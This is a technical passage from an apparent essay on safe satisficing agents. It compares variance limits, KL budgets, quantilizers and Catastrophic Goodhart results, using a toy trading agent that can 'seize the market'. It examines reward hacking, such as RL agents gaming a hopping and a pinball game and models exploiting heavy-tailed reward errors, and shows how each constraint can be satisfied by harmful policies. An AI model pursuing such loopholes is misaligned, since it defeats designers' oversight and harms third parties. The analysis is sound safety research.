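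Step 1 can also bring back the behaviour the design was meant to avoid. If the target lies outside an action's range, the agent moves it to the nearest end of that range, and from then on it has to act as a maximizer or a minimizer. Suppose the target is 15, and one action leads to totals between 0 and 12 while another leads to totals between 20 and 1,000. If the agent takes the first action, its target becomes 12, and it must then get the highest total it can. The project suggests calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones, which would help if the designers had suitable policies available.

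Another option is to also rescale the target in step 1, instead of moving it to the end of the range. This avoids extremes but makes results more variable. Suppose an agent can buy one apple a day for two days and wants one in total. It would toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy, and half the time it would end up with either none or two, whereas the original step 1 would get it exactly one.

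The method also works for targets that are ranges, including "at least 10". An agent with that target begins as a satisficer, free to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* explains that the range may shrink as the agent carries it forward, and in later states its upper end may fall below the maximum, so that the agent can no longer maximize. How much protection this gives depends on which actions the agent has chosen by then, because the algorithm accepts any under-achiever and any over-achiever, and the designers have to supply the criteria for picking them.

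## Does a limit on variance repair the rule?

Carrying a target forward keeps the average result where the designers want it, but individual results can still scatter widely around that average. Designers could limit the scatter directly, by letting the agent follow a policy only if

E[U] ≥ c and Var(U) ≤ v,

where v is a second number that they choose beforehand. Investors have weighed average returns against variance since Harry Markowitz proposed doing so in 1952. A year later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the French economist Maurice Allais argued that people care about the dispersion of utility as well as its average. In Allais's formula a high enough average can make up for a lot of dispersion. Under a fixed limit it can't, so a policy with too much variance fails however good its average is.

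### What the limit guarantees

Without an upper limit on utility, a threshold on the average guarantees nothing about the chance of a decent result. Adding a variance limit changes that, because of a theorem called Cantelli's inequality. If a policy has expected utility μ and a variance of at most v, then for any a above zero

P(U ≤ μ − a) ≤ v/(v + a²).

With μ = 10 and v = 9, the chance of ending at 0 or below is at most 9/109, or 8.3%.

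To prove this, let X = μ − U be the shortfall, which averages 0 and whose square averages at most v. For any s above zero, (X + s)² averages at most v + s². Whenever X is at least a, (X + s)² is at least (a + s)², so P(X ≥ a) × (a + s)² is at most v + s². Dividing by (a + s)² gives an upper limit on the probability, and s = v/a makes that limit as small as possible.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that no tighter bound based only on the mean and variance holds for every distribution. For each limit below, some policy with an expected utility of 10 reaches the bound exactly.

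| Variance limit | Largest chance of ending at 0 or below | A policy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.3% | 10.9 with probability 91.7%, otherwise 0 |
| 20 | 16.7% | Steady with probability 5/6, otherwise Idle |
| 100 | 50% | A coin toss between 20 and 0 |
| 9,900 | 99% | Seizure with probability 1%, otherwise Idle |

Assuming that results follow a bell curve can make an agent look much safer than it is. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a bell curve puts the chance of ending at 0 or below at about 0.04%. Tangri and Calliess trained a simulated robot to run fast on a limited battery budget, and the budget ended up about six standard deviations above the robot's average use. A bell curve would predict an overrun about once in a billion runs, but the robot overran its budget in 0.2% of them. Cantelli's inequality allows a rate of up to about 2.6%.

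Tangri and Calliess's training method uses the inequality to keep the chance of exceeding a cost limit below 2%. Across three simulated tasks, it violated the limit least often of the five methods they compared, with average rates between 0.2% and 1.6%. Keeping violations low meant giving up some reward. In a task that involved steering around hazards, their method and a rival each stayed within the limit in 87% of training runs, but theirs earned an average reward of 4.0 and the rival 6.4. The rival's results varied so much that the gap may be partly luck, but they acknowledge that any test that guards against every possible distribution will reject some policies whose real risk is acceptable.

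### The trading agent with a limit of 9

The table applies both tests to the trading agent, with c = 10 and v = 9.

| Policy | Expected utility | Variance | Omitted harm | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12 | 0 | None | Yes |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | None | No |
| Long shot | 20 | about 20 million | None | No |
| 1% Seizure, 99% Idle | 10 | 9,900 | Grave, 1% of the time | No |
| 5/6 Steady, 1/6 Idle | 10 | 20 | None | No |
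| Seizure | 1,000 | 0 | Grave | Yes |
| Seize-and-discard | 12 | 0 | Grave | Yes |

The limit on variance works well against reckless gambles. Under the threshold alone, Ruin, which loses 1,000 for certain, could make up to 49.5% of a mixture with Seizure, and the limit cuts that to about 1 in 444,000. In a mixture with Steady, Ruin's largest share falls from 0.2% to about 1 in 114,000.

The limit also excludes the harmless mixture of Steady and Idle. Designers could fix this by raising v to 20, and any value from 20 to just below 9,900 would still exclude both Long shot and the 1% mixture with Seizure. But the first table shows that the guarantee weakens quickly as v rises.

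No choice of v excludes Seizure, because its variance is 0 and no policy can have less. An upper limit of 15 on expected utility would exclude it, but not Seize-and-discard. For an agent that chooses uniformly at random from its original list, the variance limit raises the chance of grave harm from 1/2 to 2/3. Two of the four acceptable policies were harmful before the limit, and removing Long shot leaves three policies, two of them harmful.

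Measuring variability in some other way wouldn't help. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures, including the standard deviation and the average gap between two independent results. Under the definition used in the paper, any measure of variability is zero for a certain result, so Seizure scores zero on all nine. A coin toss between Steady and Seize-and-discard also scores zero, since both yield 12, although it gravely harms other people half the time.

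The agent calculates the variance from the same profit figures as the average, so the variance contains no information about harm that profit leaves out. SatisfIA gives a related reason for not adopting satisficing: the agent still works from an objective function that may be wrong, so satisficing doesn't address Goodhart's law. The variance limit requires the agent to be sure of its profit, and one way to achieve that is to control whatever the profit depends on.

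Real trading is uncertain, which makes this worse. Suppose Steady had one chance in ten of making nothing. Its expected utility would be 10.8, still above the threshold, but its variance would be 12.96, so it would fail. Of the five original policies, only the two that seize the market would pass. The agent might be able to reduce the uncertainty harmlessly by buying insurance. If an insurer charged 1.5 and paid 12 after a failure, the agent could trade as usual and end with 10.5 every time. But the rule doesn't distinguish between buying insurance and taking over the market, since both bring the variance to zero.

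A variance limit makes more sense when variation in the measured quantity is itself the harm. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a variance penalty to the manufacture of superconductors, where an erratic process wastes material and damages equipment. The method reduced the standard deviation of total reward per run by 63%. A factory that wants uniform wire can measure that uniformity, but the trading agent's designers are worried about something they haven't measured.

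### Penalizing good luck

Variance counts results above the average as well as those below it. Suppose one policy yields 10 for certain, and another yields 10 with a 90% chance and 30 with a 10% chance. The second policy dominates the first, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. It has an expected utility of 12 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36, so it fails any variance limit below 36, while the first policy passes.

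The agent could make the second policy acceptable by destroying part of its winnings. If it threw away 10 whenever it won 30, it would end with 20, and the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9, just within the limit. The rule therefore gives the agent a reason to waste profit, even though profit increases its utility.

*Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) credits Maccheroni and colleagues with pointing out this conflict with dominance in 2009. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) gives an example from investing. Investment A returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, while B returns −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. B is at least as good in every case, but its ratio of average return to standard deviation is 0.80, compared with 0.81 for A. An investor could raise B's ratio to 0.82 by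 giving away part of its best return, reducing it from 2.4 to 1.5.

Their repair lets the investor disregard surplus when calculating the variance. A satisficer could do the same, accepting a policy if it would pass both tests after subtracting some amount, zero or more, from each result. The policy with a 10% chance of 30 would then pass, because the agent can ignore the extra 20 without destroying it. Long shot would still fail, because its prize has to count for at least 500,000 to keep the average at 10, and that leaves a variance of about 5 million. This version fixes the conflict with dominance and still excludes the reckless gambles, but Seizure passes as easily as before.

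A weaker fix is to limit semi-variance, which counts only results below the average. The policy with a 10% chance of 30 has a semi-variance of 0.9 × (10 − 12)² = 3.6, so it passes. If the prize were 50, however, the average would rise to 14, and the ordinary result of 10 would be further below it. The semi-variance would then be 0.9 × (10 − 14)² = 14.4, and the policy would fail because of its larger prize.

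### Finding a policy that passes

Two policies that each have zero variance can break the limit when mixed. If one yields H for certain and the other L, following the first with probability p gives a variance of

p(1 − p)(H − L)².

A coin toss between Steady and Seizure has a variance of 244,036 and fails the limit, although each policy passes on its own. Under the expected-utility threshold alone, any mixture of acceptable policies is acceptable.

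An agent can also get around the limit by mixing actions. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) considers a choice between one action with a mean and variance of 0 and another with a mean and variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed 1/2, an agent that doesn't randomize has to take the first action and earns nothing. An agent that randomizes can take the second action a quarter of the time, even though that action alone exceeds the limit, and earn 0.25 on average with a variance of about 0.44.

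Mannor and Tsitsiklis mainly study how hard it is to find an acceptable policy. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, actions and rewards, they ask whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least λ and a variance of at most v. This is the variance-limited satisficer's rule in different notation. The answer depends on what the policy may take into account.

| What the agent's choice may depend on | Difficulty |
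|---|---|
| The time and the current state | Strongly NP-hard |
| The time, the current state and the total reward so far | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard |

These results hold whether or not the agent may randomize, and even if the designers ask only for a variance of zero, whatever the average. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. If the designers set a threshold on the average alone, the agent could find the highest attainable average in polynomial time by working backwards from the end of the task, and then compare it with the threshold.

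The proof for the two NP-hard cases uses another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the list into a task that ends immediately with a reward of 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent goes through the numbers one by one and chooses whether to gain or lose each amount. Since the total is 0 half the time, the variance is zero only if the total is always 0. For the list 3, 5, 8, the agent can gain 3, gain 5 and lose 8. For 3, 5, 9, no set of choices gives a total of 0. An efficient way to find a zero-variance policy would therefore also solve this splitting problem efficiently.

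This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. When all rewards are whole numbers of modest size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a method for determining in reasonable time whether some policy that may randomize and use the whole history has a mean of *exactly* λ and a variance of at most v. For a mean of *at least* λ, they found only an approximate method, which allows small errors in both the mean and the variance. They left open whether an exact method exists.

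They also show that the limit can make an agent turn down rewards after a lucky start. Suppose the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to take another 1. To keep the variance of its total at zero, it has to take the extra 1 if it first received 0 and refuse it if it first received 1. More generally, an agent that does unexpectedly well early on may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the average.

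*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) offers a practical method for a related problem, maximizing the average minus a multiple of the variance. This is difficult because the variance depends on the average, which the agent doesn't know until it has chosen its whole policy. The algorithm starts with a guess at the average. It then works backwards, keeping track of the reward so far, to find the best policy when deviations are measured from that guess. It replaces the guess with that policy's true average and repeats. The algorithm always reaches a policy that small changes can't improve, but it is sure to find the best policy overall only under an extra condition. In the paper's tests, it found the best policy for investing and for managing queues, but only a local optimum for managing inventory.

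An agent that learns from experience also has to estimate the variance. Luo and colleagues found that training on variance-based measures made policy updates unstable. Variance also squares deviations, which gives rare, large ones a great deal of weight. Many methods train a second network to estimate the variance, and its errors can mislead the agent. Panda and colleagues replace that network with simple statistics on how much the agent's own value estimates fluctuate. Their proof that learning converges requires these statistics to be bounded but not accurate, so the evidence that the method reduces the variance of actual results comes only from their experiments.

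The risk of rare disasters is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a policy usually makes 12 but has a one in 50,000 chance of losing 1,000,000. Its true expected utility is about −8 and its variance is about 20 million, so it fails both tests. But an agent that tried it 1,000 times in a simulator would have a 98% chance of seeing no losses, in which case it would estimate an average of 12 and a variance of zero, and accept the policy. Tangri and Calliess report a similar limitation in their method. Its estimates stay stable under strict limits only if costs occur in a good share of runs, so it is least dependable when the only cost is a rare catastrophe.

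### Fourteen apples

Heitzig's project considered using variance to choose between the two actions its algorithm mixes at each step. Calculating the variance of the final total requires predicting the agent's own later choices, so the project first tried measures that cover only the next step.

In its example, an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples. Each day it can harvest up to six or eat up to six. An easy plan is to harvest two a day.

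The squared deviation of aspiration is the squared difference between the agent's current target and the target it would have after an action, divided by the square of the attainable range. Keeping this small tends to keep the variance small, because randomizing between actions with different targets adds to the variance. But the measure is little help in choosing an action here. On the first day, 14 is attainable whatever the agent does, so every action leaves the target unchanged and scores zero, whether the agent harvests six apples or eats six. If it put off harvesting for too long, it would have to harvest the maximum at the end.

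The project then tried to penalize extremes directly, in two ways. One is to use the squared extremity of aspiration, which measures how far the target is from the middle of the range that an action leaves attainable. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, its total for the week can be anywhere from a − 36 to a + 36, so the middle is a. Since the target is 14, harvesting six brings the middle as close to the target as possible. The next day the agent needs eight more and harvests six again. It then harvests two and rests for the last four days.

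The squared extremity of Delta measures how extreme that day's harvest is, so harvesting nothing scores best. The agent harvests nothing for four days because it can still collect 14 apples in the days left. It then has to take two on the fifth day and six on each of the last two days.

| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the remaining target | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
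| Extremity of the day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

The two schedules are the reverse of each other because an agent that wants an unremarkable remaining target harvests as much as it can now, while one that wants an unremarkable day puts everything off. Neither agent considers what its choice will require later, so both harvest the maximum on two days, which the measures were supposed to prevent. Adding the two measures together doesn't solve the problem. The agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one. After that, it decides at random each day whether to take the last apple, until it has taken it or reaches the final day.

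The project later proposed measures that look further ahead, such as the expected distance between the starting state and the final one, but it recommends against strictly minimizing any of them. Only a few actions may achieve the lowest score, particularly near the end of a task, which leaves little room for other safety criteria. Many members of the team also believe that some randomness makes an agent safer. Finally, if a combined safety score leaves something out, minimizing it would repeat the mistake of maximizing a flawed utility function.

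Instead, the agent would choose each candidate action with a probability proportional to

e^(−β × score),

where a low score is good and β determines how strongly the agent favours low scores. If β is zero, it ignores the scores and chooses uniformly at random. If β is very large, it almost always takes the action with the lowest score. The project suggests setting β so that the most likely action is a fixed number of times likelier than the least likely one. It also suggests first removing actions that score badly on one safety measure, then filtering by another, and using the soft rule only for the final choice. That way, a good score on one measure can't make up for a bad score on another.

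The filters matter because the soft rule gives every action some chance of being chosen. Even if the scores correctly make a harmless action 100 times more likely than a harmful one, the agent has about a 1% chance of doing harm at each step. This risk builds up, as it did when the trading agent kept redrawing its 1% mixture.

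## Does a limit on departure from ordinary behaviour repair the rule?

No limit on variance rules out seizing the market, because the profit is certain. But a seizure is very unusual behaviour for a trader, so designers can try to prevent it without specifying what is wrong with it. They describe ordinary behaviour with a base distribution and limit how far the agent may depart from it.

Suppose human traders do nothing on 60% of days and trade normally on 40%, and the designers assign a seizure a probability of one in a million. An agent that copied this base would have an expected utility of about 4.8, almost all of it from Steady. To reach the threshold of 10, it has to depart from the base, and the designers' measure of departure determines where.

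### Limiting an average or a maximum

Write B(x) for the probability of policy x under the base and P(x) for its probability under the agent's own mixture. The ratio P(x)/B(x) is the number of times likelier the agent makes x. A density-ratio limit caps this ratio for every policy separately. A KL budget caps the average of its logarithm,

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)),

which is zero for an agent that copies the base and positive for any other. KL stands for the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, and the unit is the nat.

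The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of the ratios by which policies become more likely. If no policy becomes more than e (about 2.72) times more likely, no logarithm exceeds 1, so the KL divergence can't exceed 1 nat. But a KL divergence below 1 nat doesn't keep every ratio below e, because even a huge ratio adds little to the average if the agent rarely follows that policy.

| Base probability of Seizure | Highest probability with a KL budget of 1 nat | Highest probability with every log ratio capped at 1 |
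|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 2.7 in a trillion |

If the probability of a seizure in the base distribution falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the maximum probability that the KL budget allows falls by only about half, while the maximum that the density-ratio limit allows falls by a factor of a million.

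### The smallest departure that reaches 10

Designers might ask the agent to meet its threshold with as little KL as possible. This works as a selection rule, and its answer is

P(x) = B(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where β is just large enough to bring the expected utility up to c, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that nothing does better, take any other mixture P′ with an expected utility E′[U] of at least c. Splitting ln(P′/B) into ln(P′/P) + ln(P/B) and averaging under P′ gives

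KL(P′‖B) = KL(P′‖P) + βE′[U] − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least βc. So P′ departs from ordinary behaviour by at least βc − ln Z, which is exactly how far P departs from it.

For the trading agent, β is about 0.00855 and the policy departs from the base by 0.038 nats. The agent does nothing 57.2% of the time, trades normally 42.3% of the time and seizes the market 0.49% of the time, about 4,900 times as often as the base does. It could instead have reached an expected utility of 10 by following Steady with probability 5/6 and Idle otherwise. That harmless mixture departs from the base by 0.40 nats, about ten times as much.

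The policy with the least KL divergence from ordinary behaviour therefore hardly trades more than before and makes up the shortfall with seizures. It makes Seizure about 4,900 times as likely as the base does. The logarithm of 4,900 is about 8.5, but KL divergence multiplies it by the policy's probability of Seizure, which is only 0.0049, so the seizures contribute about 0.04 nats. Reaching 10 through Steady instead would mean changing what the agent does on more than 40% of days. Making Seizure less likely in the base hardly helps. If the base put it at one in a trillion, the least-KL policy would still seize the market 0.44% of the time.

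### Satisficing as a short search

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, arrived at the same formula from a different direction. They wanted to describe decision-makers for whom deliberation is costly, such as an antelope that has to choose an escape route before the predator arrives. Their decision-maker starts with habitual probabilities, the base, and maximizes

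E[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖B).

If β is zero, the agent follows its ordinary behaviour, and as β grows it becomes a maximizer. Ortega and Braun note that one can read the solution either as the best expected utility for a given information budget or as the least committed distribution that achieves a given expected utility. The second reading describes the least-KL satisficer.

Ortega and Braun also connect the formula to Simon's satisficing. Explicitly solving this problem would be harder than deciding without limits, which seems paradoxical. They therefore suppose that the decision-maker searches at random and stops when its resources run out. For example, it might draw m options from the base and keep the best, where m serves the same function as β.

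For the trading agent, though, the search and the formula give very different results. With four draws, the chance of drawing Idle every time is only 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the expected utility is about 10.4, which is enough to reach the threshold. Each draw adds a one-in-a-million chance of a seizure, so the total chance is 4 in a million. The formula gives 0.49%, more than a thousand times as much. Ortega and Braun prove that the two distributions converge as the number of draws grows, but with this base they come close only after several million draws, when both put almost all their probability on Seizure.

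*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a search that reproduces the formula exactly. The agent draws an option from the base and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U*)), or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. If it rejects the option, it draws again. U* is an aspiration level, and the method is exact only if U* is at least as high as the best utility available, so the trading agent would have to aspire to 1,000. It would then reject Steady 99.98% of the time and draw about 4,900 options on average before accepting one. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being a seizure, which over that many draws adds up to the 0.49%.

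An agent with a threshold of 10, like Simon's, could accept the first proposal that met it. It would need 2.5 draws on average and seize the market with probability 2.5 in a million. The least-KL rule is dangerous because it tends to reject acceptable options while waiting for a spectacular one.

### Quantilizers

Accepting the first draw worth at least 10 is equivalent to sampling from the top 40% of the base. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer generalizes this to any fraction q. Carey (2019) defines the procedure formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The agent ranks all actions from highest to lowest expected utility, goes down the list until it has covered a fraction q of the base's probability, and samples from that part in proportion to the base. If including all of the last action's probability would take the total past q, the agent counts only enough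 of it to reach q.

With q = 0.48, the trading agent's top fraction contains all of Seizure, all of Steady, and 8 of Idle's 60 percentage points. Dividing each of these shares by 0.48 gives the probabilities in the last row below. The final column subtracts 5,000 for the harm of each seizure, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Steady | Seizure | KL in nats | Expected profit | Expected profit minus harm |
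|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base | 40% | 1 in a million | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Least KL that reaches 10 | 42.3% | 0.49% | 0.038 | 10 | −14.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.48 | 83.3% | 2.1 in a million | 0.40 | 10 | 9.99 |

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. So if harm is measured by a quantity that is never negative, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that under the base. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from following the base, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, or even what the harm consists of. The bound also limits the probability of Seize-and-discard, which neither a threshold nor a variance limit could distinguish from Steady. If the base gives it a probability of one in a million,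 the quantilizer gives it at most 2.1 in a million.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected utility of any agent that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. It does this by raising the probability of the highest-ranked actions to that limit and dropping the rest. An agent that exceeds the limit for some action has a weaker guarantee against hidden harm, because all of the harm might come from that action.

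The guarantee does depend on the hidden term being a cost. Carey splits the designers' real goal into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k when people demonstrate the task. If it can also be positive, up to some limit b, the most the quantilizer can lose is

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the loss is at most 10 if hidden benefits are impossible, but it can reach 55 if they can be as large as 5. In the worst case, the 90% of behaviour that the quantilizer discards has a hidden benefit of 5 each time, which conceals a loss of 55 in the 10% it keeps. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

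Carey tested quantilizers on three games with a flawed stated reward, comparing them with pure imitation and with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced and scored indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner on the real goal in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from samples of human play and only approximated the right distribution, so the results depended on the quality of that approximation as well as the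 merits of the rule.

### Repeated use and the choice of base

MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. The problem is easiest to see when the agent quantilizes each step instead of the whole policy. Suppose seizing a market takes 20 steps, and a human trader would take each one half the time for unrelated reasons. Under the base distribution, the chance of all 20 steps is then 1 in 1,048,576. If each step ranks in the top half of the options at its stage, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is certain to take all 20 and seize the market. Each step is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but these factors multiply over the 20 steps. Quantilizing once over whole policies would keep the chance of a seizure below 2 in a million, provided the designers had a trustworthy base distribution over whole policies.

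*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. A standard method for events missing from the records is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives seizing the market a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 days without a seizure. If the true figure is one in a million, the learned base distribution makes a seizure 100 times too likely, and a quantilizer that reaches 10 would seize the market about once in 5,000 days. A designer who assigned unseen events a probability of zero would also rule out every new and useful policy.

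Ordinary behaviour may also be harmful. The bound compares the quantilizer with an agent that copies the base. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026) instead judge damage against what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. If the base is already much worse than deploying no agent, staying within a factor of 1/q of the base gives little assurance of safety.

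A quantilizer also cannot do much that the base never does. To meet a threshold of 15, the trading agent has to seize the market at least 0.3% of the time, because nothing else in its base is worth more than 12. That would make seizure about 3,000 times more likely than in the base, which requires a q of about 0.0003.

Sources differ on whether a quantilizer would remain one. A satisficer might meet its threshold by building a maximizer, and MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. The two claims are compatible because the protection MIRI describes comes from the base distribution. That protection would weaken if people routinely handed difficult decisions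 to powerful optimizers, because delegation would then be ordinary behaviour.

### Heavy tails

For years, developers training a language model on a reward learned from human preferences have commonly penalised the model in proportion to its KL from the original model. They hope the reward is accurate enough near the original model's behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this hope is justified depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare.

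They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Their first theorem is that if rewards under the base are heavy-tailed, an agent can make its expected reward arbitrarily high with arbitrarily little KL. Suppose the trading agent has a series of ever larger jackpots, and a jackpot worth x has a base probability of 1/x². The table shows the KL needed to add 5 to the expected utility with each jackpot.

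| Jackpot | Base probability | New probability | Times likelier | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 0.038 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 5 million | 0.00007 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 200 million | 5 billion | 0.0000001 |

The agent gets the same 5 units each time, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. There is then no least-KL satisficer, because for every policy that reaches the threshold, another reaches it with a lower KL divergence.

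The second theorem covers light tails, where a KL budget does limit the expected reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the budget. The third extends the first to settings like text generation, where each new token has a predictable effect and the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, these results mean that if V is light-tailed but errors make U heavy-tailed, a model can earn a very high reward while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

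Their fourth theorem is more encouraging. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the expected true utility grow without limit. This is because the factor e^(βU) in the formula for P splits into e^(βV) × e^(βX), so with independence the agent favours high true utility exactly as strongly as if there were no error. This argument requires both factors to have finite averages for every β, as they do when V and X follow bell curves.

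One agent in the paper closely resembles a satisficer. It maximizes σ(E[U]) − KL, where σ is a function that levels off. (The paper prints a plus sign, but the argument requires a minus.) Once the average reward is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the agent gains more by reducing its KL. If errors are heavy-tailed, it can keep the average high with almost no KL by relying on a tiny chance of an enormous error. All its near-optimal policies are therefore about as useful as the base policy.

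Bounding the reward of each outcome would prevent this, because a bounded reward can't have heavy tails. But Kwa and colleagues illustrate a drawback with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

They are more tentative about the usual setup, in which the developer subtracts a fixed multiple of KL from an uncapped reward. There, the useless low-KL policies are only one of many families that score well, and the result depends on how training goes. If the developer instead caps the KL at a fixed value, they think it likely that true utility ends up near the base's level. They argue informally that an agent under such a cap can raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and that when the average is already large, it loses little by giving worse ordinary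 answers.

The last two theorems replace KL with a threshold. The agent samples from the base and keeps only outcomes where U is at least t, which Kwa and colleagues say could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. As t grows, the result again depends on the tails. If X is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, a very high score almost always comes from one huge error, and the expected true utility falls back to its ordinary level. If X's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true utility grows without limit. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent. They also apply only as the threshold rises indefinitely, so they don't show that a satisficer whose threshold stays at 10 would fail.

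Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of the scores given by two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for a departure of more than 13 nats from its ordinary behaviour. Both reward models therefore looked light-tailed, though the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and colleagues call the two models small and medium, and the result may not hold for the much larger ones that developers train now.

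### When errors depend on the goal

Earlier experiments had found that optimizing a learned reward too hard does make models worse, which light tails and independence together should prevent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is what fails, and they show how little it takes. Let V follow a standard bell curve. Let X follow a wider one when V is between −1 and 1, and let it be zero otherwise. The error then averages zero for every value of V and has light tails. But very high scores now come only from outcomes where V is at most 1, so selecting for higher scores can't raise the true utility beyond that. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because among those outcomes a higher V still makes a high score likelier.)

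Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the independence assumption. They conclude that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect: the goal keeps rising as the score does, even though the correlation between them fades. Their proof covers only a goal and an error that jointly follow a bell curve, with the goal varying more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and k their covariance, the expected goal among outcomes that score above a high level m is about

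m(a + k)/(a + b + 2k).

The condition that a exceeds b is essential. With a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so the goal falls without limit as the score rises. A KL budget doesn't prevent the goal from falling. In the same example, an agent that uses 1 nat of its budget to raise its score gains 2 points and lowers the true goal by 0.5. Light tails therefore protect the designers only if the errors are not too large and too strongly opposed to the goal.

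Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than when the error and the goal are independent and performance only returns to its ordinary level. A lighter tail makes the fall faster. This reverses the usual lesson that lighter tails are safer, but it depends on the link they chose between the error and the goal.

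### Stricter measures of departure

Designers can choose a measure between KL and the density-ratio limit. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm,

χ² = Σ P(x)²/B(x) − 1,

so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place all three measures in one family, the Rényi divergences, with an order that sets how much weight extreme ratios get. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and the limit of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

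| Measure, limited to 1 nat | Highest probability of Seizure | What keeps expected utility finite |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 (KL) | 9.5% | Light tails under the base |
| Order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.13% | A finite variance under the base |
| Infinite order (largest ratio) | 2.7 in a million | A finite average under the base |

The middle row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows that an agent can move the average of any quantity, including profit or a harm that nobody wrote down, by at most √(χ² × variance), with the variance taken under the base. If the trading agent reaches 10 with the smallest possible chi-squared divergence, it follows Steady 82% of the time and seizes the market 0.015% of the time. It seizes the market about 33 times less often than under the least-KL rule, but 70 times more often than under the quantilizer.

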